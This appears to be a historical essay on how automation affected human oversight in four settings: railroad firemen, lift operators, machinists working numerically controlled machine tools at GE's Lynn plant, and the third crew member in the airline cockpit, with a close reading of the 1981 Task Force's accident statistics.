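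Emergency Board No. 154 wrote in a 1963 footnote that if its proposals left too few firemen to supply trained engineers, the parties should negotiate a training programme. The same report said that railroads need not hire new firemen, with some exceptions. Both sides wanted to avoid mass dismissals. *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R. Co* (1964), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, records that they agreed the jobs should disappear gradually as men left. This was the humane choice for the men already at work, but it kept new men from entering the trade. A railroad that keeps its older firemen and hires no new ones can have plenty of people in the cab for a while and still run short of engineers later.

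By 1970 the union was presenting statistics on a shortage of engineers, which it blamed on the removal of firemen. Emergency Board No. 177 rejected the case for restoring them but recommended that the railroads develop a training programme with the union's active participation. It also proposed that nobody hired after a new agreement should gain seniority as a fireman, so the class would eventually die out.

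The settlement of July 1972 let the old firemen's posts in freight and yard service disappear as their holders left, but it kept the title of fireman for trainee engineers, which firemen had long been in practice. According to the United Transportation Union, which had absorbed the firemen's brotherhood in 1969, every railroad had to maintain a programme to train firemen, qualify them and promote them to engineer. Union officers could review the programme. People hired after 19 July 1972 still joined the firemen's seniority list, contrary to the board's proposal.

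A formal training programme can cover rare faults that a fireman might never meet in years of riding along, and it doesn't depend on whether his engineer likes to teach. But a trainee who qualifies quickly has seen fewer small problems develop on ordinary runs. The settlement made the railroads responsible for training, though its terms alone don't show whether the new engineers noticed trouble as early as the old ones had.

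### New York's lift operators

New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945 and, according to a popular story about automation, this persuaded building owners to replace them. The strike was large. Keller (1945), in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, reported that members of a building workers' union had voted for it by 6,780 to 199 that May. The local represented 13,000 operators and maintenance workers in some 5,000 Manhattan loft and office buildings. The chronology in Joshua Freeman's *Working Class New York* dates the strike itself to September. Both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

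Gizmodo gives the popular version, in which the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, cost the city $100 million in taxes and changed everything. It also reports that driverless lifts existed before 1945, but that passengers who found no operator inside often walked out. The strike may have shown owners, and perhaps some passengers, how much a tall building depended on its operators.

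The timing suggests that the 1945 strike played a smaller role. The president of the building workers' union estimated that New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a news report reproduced in Realtime1960s (1963). The workforce was therefore still very large five years after the strike, and most of the decline came later, although an early drop remains possible because there is no comparable count from 1945. Manufacturers did not begin selling systems that could run a busy office building's whole group of lifts without operators until about 1950. Even without a strike, owners had wages to save and old equipment to replace. Better evidence would show whether buildings that lost their operators in the strike ordered automatic lifts sooner than similar buildings that kept theirs.

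Automation took over some of the lift operator's tasks and left others, as it had with the fireman's. On a manual lift, the operator stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors and watched the passengers. But according to Gizmodo, he would not have had time to stop if someone fell into the gap between the floor and the car. Automatic stopping and safety bumpers dealt with some of the physical dangers. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that operators stayed on partly automated lifts because some essential tasks remained and because having an operator there reassured passengers.

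When the lift operators left, the automatic machinery did not take over their job of watching over passengers. The 1963 report describes young women who would not enter an empty lift and waited for half a dozen other passengers. Some newer buildings installed television cameras, though no police figures showed that crime had increased. A guard watching a screen could see trouble in several lifts at once, but he was not in the car to deal with it. Losing the operators reduced the supply of technical skill less than losing the firemen did, because mechanics from a separate trade already repaired the lifts.

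### Type that nobody printed

Newspaper printers also protected their work, by setting type that was never used. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, groups printing with the railroads and the airline cockpit, where flight engineers were in a similar dispute, as trades with firm lines between jobs. Advertisers often sent newspapers ready-made moulds for casting printing plates, which meant the paper didn't need to set any type. The International Typographical Union's rules still required the paper's own compositors to set the same advertisement again. Proofreaders checked this second version, compositors corrected it, and the shop melted it down. Printers called it "bogus". In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law allowed the union to demand it, because the men did real work for their pay even if the publisher had no use for the result.

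Setting bogus preserved some of the compositors' skill as well as their wages, but it was almost useless for catching errors in the newspaper. The compositor worked on a duplicate, often after the advertisement had already appeared, when it was too late to keep a mistake from readers. A diesel fireman might go months without seeing anything the engineer had missed, but he was watching the track ahead while there was still time to stop the train.

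## Machinists and numerically controlled machine tools, 1946–1975

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to run these machines from a tape. In record-playback, a machinist made the tape by cutting the first part, while in numerical control, a programmer in an office made it from a drawing. Numerical control became the standard. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) argues that it did so mainly because the Air Force paid for it and managers liked the control it gave them over the work.

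### Three ways to cut a part

To mill a steel plate with a rounded corner, a machinist reads the drawing, decides on the order of the cuts, clamps the plate and chooses a cutter. He sets how fast the cutter spins and sets the feed, which is how fast the metal moves past the cutter. After a rough cut he stops to measure, then takes a lighter finishing cut. For an awkward curve he can use a tracer, which guides the cutter along a template. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes how the machinist steers with cranks and levers and follows the cut with his hands, ears and eyes. If the cutter starts to chatter, he can slow the feed at once.

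Peter Downs, a St. Louis machinist, writes in *Technology and Productivity* (1981) that machinists had to learn algebra, trigonometry, blueprint reading, precision measurement and the properties of metals. They used this knowledge both to follow their instructions and to catch errors in them. The person at the machine had the skill, the information about the cut and the authority to change it, although managers decided what he made and pressed him about how long it took.

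Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. A machinist cut the first part in the ordinary way while devices on the machine turned its movements into electrical signals and a recorder stored them on magnetic tape. On playback, motors repeated the movements and cut a copy accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The tape therefore recorded the order, speed and depth of the machinist's cuts, but not his reasons for choosing them.

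Record-playback kept planning on the shop floor, but it didn't protect every machinist. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and GE expected lower-paid workers to run the copies. Much like the operators of numerically controlled machines, those workers would have been able to see the cut, but someone else would have planned it.

Under numerical control, the programmer has to work out the whole cut before machining begins. If a plate's corner has a radius of 2 inches and the cutter a radius of a quarter of an inch, the centre of the cutter must follow an arc with a radius of 2.25 inches. If the machine can only move in straight lines, the programmer replaces the arc with short chords. A chord that spans an angle θ deviates from an arc of radius R by at most R(1 − cos(θ/2)). To stay within a thousandth of an inch, each chord can span no more than about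 3.4 degrees, so the corner takes 27 moves. The programmer adds speeds and feeds, a clerk punches the numbers into a tape, and the control unit turns them into movements of the machine. Computers later took over much of the arithmetic.

This arrangement separated the skill of planning a cut from the information gained by making it. The programmer worked from the drawing and couldn't hear the cutter, while the operator, who could, might not know why the programmer had chosen that path or speed. Managers set the pace through the tape, and the operator could change only what the machine's controls allowed.

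### Why numerical control won

The idea for numerical control came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who sold it to the Air Force in 1949 and hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it. MIT demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952, but aircraft companies were reluctant to spend their own money on one, so the Air Force created a market. According to Noble, it spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology by 1959, bought more than 100 machines for aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, and paid these firms to learn to use them.

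The Air Force's first monitor on the MIT project, Thomas Edwards, preferred recording. He argued in 1951 that recording would cost much less because it needed no high-speed computer, whereas MIT's method required as many as 15,000 commands a minute. But MIT was already building a large digital computer with Air Force money, and its engineers wanted uses for digital techniques. Edwards convinced his immediate superior, Captain Joseph Columbro, but more senior officers felt they had invested too much in MIT's method to switch. Edwards eventually left the Air Force.

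People who had worked on record-playback at GE recalled in interviews with Noble that visitors wanted a machine that followed the engineers' instructions instead of copying a machinist. Earl Troup, who worked on GE's industrial applications, said that numerical control put managers in charge of the machine, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" GE had reason to care about control in 1947, since its workers had won a nationwide strike the year before.

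The Ford Motor Company offers better evidence about motives because someone there compared the costs. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor at Ford's River Rouge works, spent a few hours teaching two toolmakers to write numerical-control tapes for straight cuts. They programmed three typical parts, and the programming office prepared tapes for the same parts on its computer. The toolmakers' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. Ford used it for a year and a half. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that programming should stay with its members, and Ford ordered Kuhn to return to the office method. The trial covered only three parts and the account is Kuhn's own, but cost does not easily explain Ford's decision.

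Ford's toolmakers were using numerical control, so the choice of tape did not determine who would write the program. The umpire for disputes between General Motors and the union that represented Ford's toolmakers separated these two questions in a 1961 ruling. General Motors had installed a tape-controlled drill at a Detroit plant and assigned the programming to an engineer outside the union. The umpire ruled that toolmakers should keep this work because it was planning they had always done. The drill was simple enough to program by hand, but the union did not win similar control over programs for complex curves, which Ford prepared by computer.

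### Objections to Noble's account

Record-playback had technical limits. It could copy only what a machinist or a tracer could do, but the Air Force wanted wing panels that needed coordinated movement along five axes. Errors could enter during both recording and playback, and any flaw in a template was copied onto the tape. Making a recording also took a machine out of production. GE's version had about two hundred electronic tubes, and many visitors thought it too complicated for a workshop. Holmes said the project ran out of money before he could fix its faults, and GE tried to sell the system to machine builders instead of the small workshops that might have wanted it.

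A firm could have rejected record-playback for any of these reasons without wishing to weaken its machinists. Noble accepts the limit on complex parts, but replies that machinists could already do more than 90% of the work in the metal trades. This is a good argument for record-playback in an ordinary workshop, but a weaker one against the Air Force, which was paying for the other 10%. Still, the Air Force's own project did consider recording. In 1951 the machine builder Giddings and Lewis won a contract for a five-axis mill by offering a tracer with record-playback, but switched to numerical control before finishing the machine.

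The evidence of intent also has gaps. GE's engineers explained their visitors' reactions about thirty years later, and vital Air Force records were gone when Noble began his research. His documents show that many managers welcomed greater control, but not that numerical control would have lost if managers had cared only about cost and accuracy.

In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange about who used numerically controlled machines. B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die computing company in Michigan, argued that Noble had generalised from aerospace. Kuttner estimated that about 90% of the machines were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, and said that experienced machinists there both planned and made the cuts. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, called parts of it overstated and doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.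 But he also challenged Kuttner's figures. A 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist* found that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment.

Neither man's point shows why the Air Force and its contractors chose the technology thirty years earlier. Small firms could buy it later, once it had become cheaper, and let their machinists program it. Noble's position is less rigid than Fallows suggests. In his 1979 essay, Noble wrote that the results depended on the relative strength of workers and managers, and often differed from what the designers had expected.

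### What operators still had to correct

In the example of the rounded corner, the programmer assumed that the cutter's radius was exactly a quarter of an inch. Once the cutter has worn down by two thousandths of an inch, the edge of the plate comes out two thousandths too large, twice the permitted error, even though the machine has followed every instruction. Castings cause a similar problem because they vary in thickness, and a feed that suits a thin layer of metal may break the cutter when it meets a thick one. The programs were often wrong too. When operators at GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, first tried a new program, they had an above 90% chance of finding an error.

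At McDonnell-Douglas, an aircraft maker in St. Louis, Downs reported that numerically controlled mills cut parts to the right outline but let their thickness drift, so the company still had to inspect every part. The mills needed so much correction by hand that the company trained only very skilled operators on them, although the workers who set up the machines and made the clamps needed less skill than before. Yet Downs thought a company could train replacements in a few days during a strike. He was thinking of loading, starting and stopping the machine, which a newcomer can learn faster than when to distrust the program. Researchers later surveyed plants to find out how common these changes in skill were.

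Some of the machine's designers underestimated this work. Frank Stulen, who had worked with Parsons, recalled hearing that the MIT engineers would rather have law students run their machine, because machinists would distrust the numbers and tinker with it.

Most operators had a button that stopped the machine in an emergency and a dial called the feed override. Turning the dial to 80% made the cutter advance at 80% of the programmed speed, which could save a worn tool or improve the finish of a rough casting. The dial also let operators agree on a pace among themselves. At a Cleveland plant of the engineering firm TRW, supervisors noticed that operators on every shift had set their dials to 80%.

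TRW's managers responded by programming the feeds at 120% of the speed they wanted, so that a dial set to 80% gave 96% of that speed. This may have restored output, but it made the program a less reliable guide. A newcomer who trusted it and set the dial to 100% would cut a fifth too fast. Managers at some other companies locked the overrides and accepted worse parts. Hamilton Standard, an aircraft supplier, installed switches that disconnected the dial without the operator's knowledge, making it what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An operator there might hear the cutter straining, turn the dial down and believe the danger had passed.

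Operators also deceived managers. At Lynn they used a screwdriver to reset the face of the dial so that it read 100% while the machine ran slower. Operators used the same control to catch faults and to limit output, so a record of its settings would not show which they were doing. This is a problem for any study that counts overrides as evidence of good oversight.

### The pay dispute at Lynn

GE's River Works at Lynn made aircraft engines and employed about ten thousand industrial workers, represented by Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers. GE put operators of ordinary lathes in pay grade R-19 and operators of numerically controlled lathes two grades lower, in R-17, although the two groups often made the same parts. The company argued that the tape had made the job easier. The union replied that operators still had to watch for trouble, check measurements and adjust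 tools in the middle of a cut.

According to Noble, the lower grade also made the work worse. New employees took these jobs to get into the plant and left for better pay as soon as they could, so many never learned to run the lathes well. GE's production managers needed more output and were willing to pay more for it. Some secretly paid R-19 to the faster operators.

The operators filed a group complaint in December 1963. GE rejected it at every stage and refused to let an arbitrator decide. On 6 October 1964, after learning that two of their colleagues were getting the higher rate, the operators walked out. About 600 people joined the strike, which lasted a week. GE then offered R-19 if the union would accept new rules on layoffs and transfers that weakened seniority. The union refused, and on 22 January 1965 it shut the whole plant. After 28 days GE conceded the higher grade and the union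 agreed only to discuss the transfer rules, which its members later rejected.

The machinists won higher wages in the strike, but no say over programs or schedules. GE still wanted the tape to control each lathe 80% of the time, and sent time-study experts to check. Supervisors offered favoured operators an even higher pay grade and took it away if output fell. The area soon had the plant's highest scrap rate and staff turnover and its lowest productivity.

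Many operators responded by doing only what their formal job required. Some told managers that if GE treated them like button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers. They stopped cleaning lint out of the tape reader, diagnosing faults and repairing broken tools, and some would not step in to prevent a crash. Managers accused them of working to rule. GE had justified the lower grade by saying that the operator could do nothing once the tape was running. When operators behaved as if this were true, the lathes turned out piles of scrap, though unreliable machines and bad scheduling also contributed.

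### The Pilot Program

By 1968 GE had 52 numerically controlled machines at Lynn, worth more than $5 million, and planned to double the number. A team of managers studied the area, concluded that the operators lacked interest largely because of how GE had structured their jobs, and proposed an experiment. GE was also abolishing piecework nearby, and local managers hoped that the experiment, which included a bonus, would make this easier for the union to accept.

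The Pilot Program began that autumn with seven lathes and a volunteer crew of 21 operators and three leaders. They had no foreman, and they received a 10% bonus, flexible lunch breaks and some training in numerical control. Each shift overlapped the next by 18 minutes so that operators could explain any problems to the people taking over. The operators tested new tapes and suggested corrections, inspected the first part of each batch, worked with maintenance staff to diagnose faults, and asked planners to correct faulty paperwork. They had always done some of this informally, but now GE acknowledged it and paid them for it.

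The experiment had a slow first year. In October 1969, a national strike against GE began, and supervisors had to run the machines for 101 days. When the operators came back, they found a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed reworking. The supervisors lacked practice, so the rework doesn't measure what machinists normally added, but it convinced some managers that the lathes needed skilled people.

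In June 1970 GE let the group manage most of its own work. Operators scheduled jobs within an overall quota, kept the production records and could reject bad parts from the workers who did the rough cutting. Noble reports that output and machine use rose at once and that losses from bad parts fell. According to figures compiled by the program's manager, Austin De Groat, GE saved a net $190,000 in 1970. The next year GE extended the program to about sixty people, who ran all the numerically controlled lathes in the area, and raised the bonus for its original members to 16%.

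By July 1972 GE's negotiators were much less positive. They agreed that attitudes had improved and grievances had fallen sharply, but they saw no significant drop in labour costs, no better use of the machines and no change in quality. Yet R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive who had visited that June, reported less scrap and rework and wrote that the area was no longer a bottleneck. Grimes also noticed that nobody could prove these gains, because GE had never recorded a firm starting point and had changed the parts several times since.

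Late in 1972 GE compared pilot operators with others who made the same parts over the same period. It measured tape time, the share of working time during which the tape controlled the machine, and found no improvement. Tape time was a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a part needs 60 minutes of automatic cutting and 30 minutes of setting up and measuring, so tape time is 67%. An operator who turns the feed down to 80% lengthens the cutting to 75 minutes and raises tape time to 71%, but makes fewer parts. If he instead spends ten extra minutes on checks and keeps the part from being scrapped, tape time drops to 60%.

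The union objected to the measure but had no figures of its own. Even good figures would have been hard to interpret, because the program had drawn some of the best machinists away from the rough-cutting areas, which then sent the program worse parts. In 1974 a manager estimated that the program cost $800,000 a year and had brought little benefit except needing one fewer foreman and, for a while, producing less scrap. De Groat's $190,000 referred to an earlier and smaller program, so both estimates could be right.

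GE decided to withdraw from the program in March 1974. After protests, it agreed to continue on a trial basis, but it put foremen back in charge and ended the flexible breaks. Relations quickly worsened. One morning a manager told everyone to switch off their machines and sweep the floor. He forgot to tell them to stop, so they swept all day. GE announced the end of the program in February 1975, and under an agreement that April it phased out the bonuses by 1979.

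Noble concludes that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to protect managers' power. Some documents support him. In 1971 an executive at headquarters questioned the long-range implications of handing managers' responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant". The union wanted to extend the program and its bonus to ordinary lathes, and GE feared this would upset pay rates across the company. But orders for military engines had become uncertain, and GE's managers said their figures showed no return on the money. Noble writes that output and quality fell after the program ended, but he gives no numbers. Researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed an independent study in 1975, but GE declined to take part. The evidence is stronger for his claim that authority mattered to GE than for his claim that GE sacrificed profit for it.

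Lynn's operators were present at their machines throughout. The 1965 strike gave experienced people a better reason to stay, but turnover remained high, so it may have done little for skill. Between June 1970 and the spring of 1974, the group nearly met all five conditions for oversight. Its members had years of practice and learned more about how the whole area worked. They got information directly from planners, programmers and the previous shift. They could refuse bad parts, and without a foreman they had more time to deal with trouble, although GE was still counting tape time. They had no authority over the program itself, since GE never taught them programming and they could only suggest changes. The arrangement lasted just under four years and involved about sixty people.

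After the foremen came back, the pilot operators kept most of what they had learned but lost their authority. In early 1975 one of them told his foreman that a tape was faulty and might ruin the parts, but the foreman ordered him to run it anyway.

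## The third crew member in the airline cockpit, 1947–1981

After the Second World War, American airlines put large four-engined aircraft on their domestic routes, usually with two pilots in the cockpit. The pilots wanted a third person to watch the engines. Nick Komons, the historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out their case in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981). A two-engined DC-3 had 188 dials, switches and other items that needed the pilots' attention, while a four-engined DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had designed it for a crew of three and gave 395 of them to a flight engineer with his own panel, leaving 234 for the pilots.

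In 1939 the board of the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), called for at least three pilots on any aircraft over 25,000 pounds, according to ALPA's *History of Pride*. A series of fatal crashes in the first half of 1947 strengthened the union's case. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and in April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

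Weight was a rough guide to the work in a cockpit, as it had been on diesel locomotives. Most of the 1947 accidents had involved the DC-4, which was exempt from the rule because it weighed only 73,000 pounds, and FAA World reports that the lack of an engineer had caused none of them. The DC-6 was heavy enough for the rule to require an engineer but had no panel for him. American Airlines complained that he would have to sit in a spare seat behind the pilots with nothing to do. The Board replied that he would be an extra pair of eyes, although he couldn't reach the controls he was supposed to take over from that seat.

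### Pilots against mechanics

The 1948 rule left open whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Nine airlines used mechanics, four used pilots and United used both. The pilots' union would not admit the mechanics as full members, so most of them formed their own union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. Members of rival unions now worked in the same cockpit. In 1955 United broke a 51-day engineers' strike by replacing the engineers with members of the pilots' union. One pilot recalled an airline where chalk marks on the cockpit floor showed each man's area of responsibility. The rivalry was bad for oversight, because an engineer who noticed a fault often had to persuade a pilot to act on it.

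Jets made the quarrel worse because one Boeing 707 or DC-8 could do the work of five DC-6s, and pilots feared for their jobs. In 1956 their union decided that a qualified pilot must fill every crew position on a jet. American had promised the third seat to its mechanics, so it avoided a pilots' strike by adding a fourth man, a pilot with full pay and no meaningful duties. Other airlines did the same, and people in the industry called the extra pilot the "featherbird". Time's *Flights Canceled* describes how the engineers' own strike over jet crews shut down Eastern Air Lines.

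The airlines needed nearly six years and the help of a presidential commission to remove the fourth crew member. By then the engineers' union had lost the third seat to the pilots' union on all but four American airlines, partly because pilots had been willing to cross the engineers' picket lines. This happened before machines replaced the engineers' work.

Pilots also learned in the third seat. At airlines such as Delta, which had put pilots there from the start, it was their first step towards becoming copilots and then captains, much as firemen on the railroads had gone on to become engineers. Mechanics who held the same job could expect to remain flight engineers.

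### The idle seat on the Boeing 737

By the mid-1960s, designers could automate most of the flight engineer's work or move it to the pilots' controls. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began to judge each new aircraft type by its crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in December 1967. The pilots' union had already adopted a policy in November 1966 requiring three pilots on future jets, according to the second part of Komons's history (FAA World, 1981).

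Members of the pilots' union, ALPA, disagreed about whether the new smaller jets needed a third crew member. Delta's pilots had agreed in 1964 to fly the DC-9 with two. In *Flying the Line*, an ALPA history by George Hopkins, a Delta pilot recalled that a colleague polled 75 DC-9 pilots after a year of flying and found only two who wanted a third. United's pilots wanted three in the 737. Their leader also knew that United would lay off many junior pilots if the 737 replaced the three-person 727 on many of its routes.

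Arbitrators settled the matter airline by airline, according to a chronology in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. (Crew complement is the number and kinds of people required to operate an aircraft.) In 1970 arbitrators kept a third pilot on United's 737s through the next contract. They thought two would eventually be enough, but a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. A year later another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because it flew in light traffic and fair weather. In 1973 Wien Air Alaska had to keep three because its conditions were more like United's. Unlike the union's blanket policy, these rulings tied the third pilot's value to where the aircraft flew.

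The 737 had no panel for a third pilot either, so he sat in the jump seat. Because an FAA inspector could claim that seat without notice, the airline couldn't give him any essential duties. He could still look out and speak up. But ALPA's history says that Wien routinely fired its 737 third pilots at the end of their first year and rehired them as beginners, so they never finished probation. A pilot the company could drop so easily would have had good reason to hesitate before correcting a captain.

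Piedmont and Frontier persuaded their pilots to give up the third crew member, Piedmont in return for higher pay and shorter hours. Wien's pilots struck in May 1977 over crew size and job security, and the company kept flying with replacements. The strikers got their jobs back in March 1979, but a board appointed by President Carter had decided that the 737 would fly with two pilots. Only United and Western still used three pilots.

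In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9, for two pilots, and Boeing was designing two-pilot cockpits for its 757 and 767. The union threatened a nationwide stoppage on 2 March 1981. To prevent it, the new Reagan administration offered an independent review, and the union's president, J. J. O'Donnell, promised to accept the result.

### The President's Task Force

Reagan appointed three people: John McLucas, a former head of both the FAA and the Air Force; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days. They borrowed experts, mostly from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, and checked the studies each side had submitted.

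Both sides had money at stake. By one estimate, a third pilot cost an airline $200,000 a year for each jet, and the union's members stood to gain or lose those jobs. McLucas and colleagues nevertheless thought both sides were sincere about safety. The union argued that three pilots were safer than two, though it didn't claim that two were unsafe. It said a third pilot, like a backup system, could take over if something failed. The manufacturers replied that he could get bored and distract the other two.

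The Task Force reported on 2 July 1981 and concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 as designed, though these still had to pass their certification tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to the union.

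Tom Ashwood, a union officer at the time, later said that the result was known beforehand and called the review a set-up between O'Donnell and the Secretary of Transportation. ALPA's history cites no document to support this, and Ashwood had opposed O'Donnell's handling of the issue. McLucas had once led the agency whose decision he was reviewing, but the Task Force published enough of its figures for others to check its reasoning.

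### Departures or flight hours

The Task Force collected data on 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It called 74 of them crew-related because federal accident investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or factor. It then calculated rates for each size of crew.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
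|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Three-member crews had 18% more crew-related accidents per departure, but two-member crews had 65% more per hour. Both comparisons use the same accidents. The ranking changes because two-member crews flew shorter trips, so they took off and landed almost twice as often per hour in the air. Dividing a group's rate per departure by its rate per hour gives its average flight length, which was about 55 minutes for two-member crews (1.46 ÷ 1.58 = 0.92 hours) and about 1 hour 48 minutes for three-member crews (1.73 ÷ 0.96 = 1.8 hours).

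Suppose that all the danger lies in taking off and landing, and that both kinds of crew have one accident per million flights. The two-member crews would then have 1.09 accidents per million hours and the three-member crews 0.56, although they are equally safe on every flight. If the danger built up evenly with time in the air, hours would be the fairer measure. McLucas and colleagues preferred departures because most accidents happen near airports, and crew-related factors appeared most often in take-off and landing accidents. That choice was sound, but it doesn't account for other differences between the aircraft. The three-member group included the Boeing 747, whose passengers and crew suffered many injuries in turbulence. These injuries explain most of the gap in total accidents per departure, the only difference the Task Force found to be statistically significant.

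The rates and totals imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-member crews and 51 with three-member crews. With so few accidents, chance could hide a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the two-member rate per departure runs from about half the three-member rate to nearly 1.4 times it. Three-member crews had the lower rate per hour, but the difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance and passes it only in some versions of the test.

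The Task Force concluded that the accident figures did not demonstrate a safety advantage for either crew size, which is a fair reading. But it also judged two-member aircraft "at least as safe", a stronger claim than the data can support, because a third crew member could have prevented a fair number of accidents without producing a clear difference in the accident rates.

Some airlines flew the 737 with two pilots and others with three, which allowed a nearly fair comparison. The Task Force found no significant difference in accidents between the two groups, but it didn't print the separate rates. The accident numbers were probably small. From 1975 to 1979, it counted only five crew-related rule violations by two-member 737 crews and three by three-member crews. Even a larger sample would have tested the effect of an extra pilot in a jump seat, not of an engineer with a panel and real work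 to do.

The investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents were no help. They described in detail what had happened but not why, and the investigators had not considered crew size as a cause in any of them.

### What the third crew member saw

The union had better evidence from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and controllers voluntarily send NASA accounts of incidents. The Task Force found 282 reports of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned height, between May 1978 and June 1980. The reports did not record crew size, so the Task Force's analysts inferred it from the narratives for 86 of the 149 reports about two-engined aircraft and divided the other 63 in proportion to each crew size's share of flights. On this basis, two-member crews reported altitude deviations significantly more often than three-member crews. They also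 reported more problems caused by distractions.

The analysts then looked at near-collisions that three-member crews had reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action. The third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of them. An equal share would have been about 33%, so he was doing at least his share of the lookout, despite a more restricted view. He didn't necessarily prevent a collision in all of those cases, because one of the pilots might have seen the other aircraft a few seconds later and still had time to turn.

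Voluntary reports are hard to interpret because their number depends on how often something happens and how often somebody notices and decides to report it. Nobody verified these reports, and crews on different aircraft may have had different reporting habits. Some pilots may also have known that their reports could help their union's case.

The FAA's file of near-collisions, which also relied on voluntary reports, shows how misleading such counts can be. Three-member crews had 25.17 reports per million departures and two-member crews had 15.09, but per million hours the rates were nearly equal, at 15.19 and 16.02. Three-member crews probably had more reports per departure because the extra person noticed more of the other traffic, or because their longer flights gave them more time to encounter it, not because a third crew member made near-collisions more likely.

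Accident reports have the opposite bias. McLucas and colleagues cited a federal study of 17 accidents during approach and landing, 12 of them with three-member crews. The third crew member warned the pilot about a departure from the proper flight path in only two of those 12. But a successful warning would have prevented the accident and kept the flight out of the study, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such warnings worked.

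The union wanted the FAA to test new aircraft in a simulator with two-person and three-person crews. Observers could have counted the faults each crew caught, including those that would never have led to an accident. The Task Force rejected the idea because it doubted that any practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from the effects of training, procedures and personality. The argument therefore rested on accident rates, which were too coarse to detect the third person's contribution, and on voluntary reports, which couldn't measure it.

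### What the union changed

The union had attacked the FAA's methods as well as its decision. Douglas, the manufacturer, estimated workload on the DC-9-80 by comparing the time pilots needed for each task with the time available. This comparison covered physical tasks but not mental effort. Douglas and FAA pilots also flew the aircraft on a mock airline schedule, with simulated equipment failures and pilots pretending to fall ill. These flights included many of the conditions that the union had proposed. When the union studied the pilots' daily logs, it found numerous errors even though the workload had never been high. The FAA's flight-test guide still lacked the chapter that should have explained how to evaluate a minimum crew.

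McLucas and colleagues thought the FAA had used the best methods available, but they recommended improvements for the next aircraft. They wanted the agency to write the missing chapter and improve the way pilots rated workload. They also wanted it to include line pilots, who fly ordinary airline services, in its certification teams and to hire more people who understood digital systems. They recommended testing crews with several pieces of equipment out of order at once, since airlines could legally dispatch aircraft in that state, and asked manufacturers to make more use of simulated airline flights.

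Other recommendations concerned the two pilots who would remain in the cockpit. Every airline should train its crews to recognise when a colleague was incapacitated, which isn't always obvious, and to take over. Copilots should hold a full airline pilot's licence with a rating for the aircraft they flew. Cabin staff should deal with passengers' problems without involving the pilots.

Not all of this resulted from the dispute. Some airlines were already training crews to work together in realistic simulator sessions, and the FAA had chosen a new collision-warning system nine days before the report came out. The union's influence is clearest in the DC-9-80 flight tests, where Douglas and the FAA used its suggestions. The FAA also planned to publish the certification requirements for each new design, beginning with the 757 and 767, so that outsiders could comment. The union had wanted more and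 had asked to take part in the process itself.

The third seat disappeared quickly. On 13 August 1981 United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with two pilots and the 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. A union official at United told FAA World that the extra pilot had put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position". Deregulation had exposed United to rivals that flew the same aircraft with two pilots, so the third pilot's job might not have lasted much longer even without the Task Force. The 757 nearly kept a third seat for its first customer, Eastern, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, the pilots' union ALPA now defends the two-pilot cockpit against proposals to cut the crew to one.

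The union lost the post but may have improved oversight, depending on how far the FAA and the airlines followed the recommendations and on what the third person had been doing. On the 737 he had no essential duties and sometimes little standing with the captain, so better testing and training for the other two could plausibly have made up for his absence. Relying on these instead of a third person was riskier on aircraft that might otherwise have carried an engineer with a panel. Supporters of three-member crews warned that the two-pilot 757 and 767 would not continuously display some of the systems information that a crew needed. A workload test before an aircraft enters service can show whether two people have enough time for their tasks, but not whether they will keep their manual flying skill after years of automatic flight.

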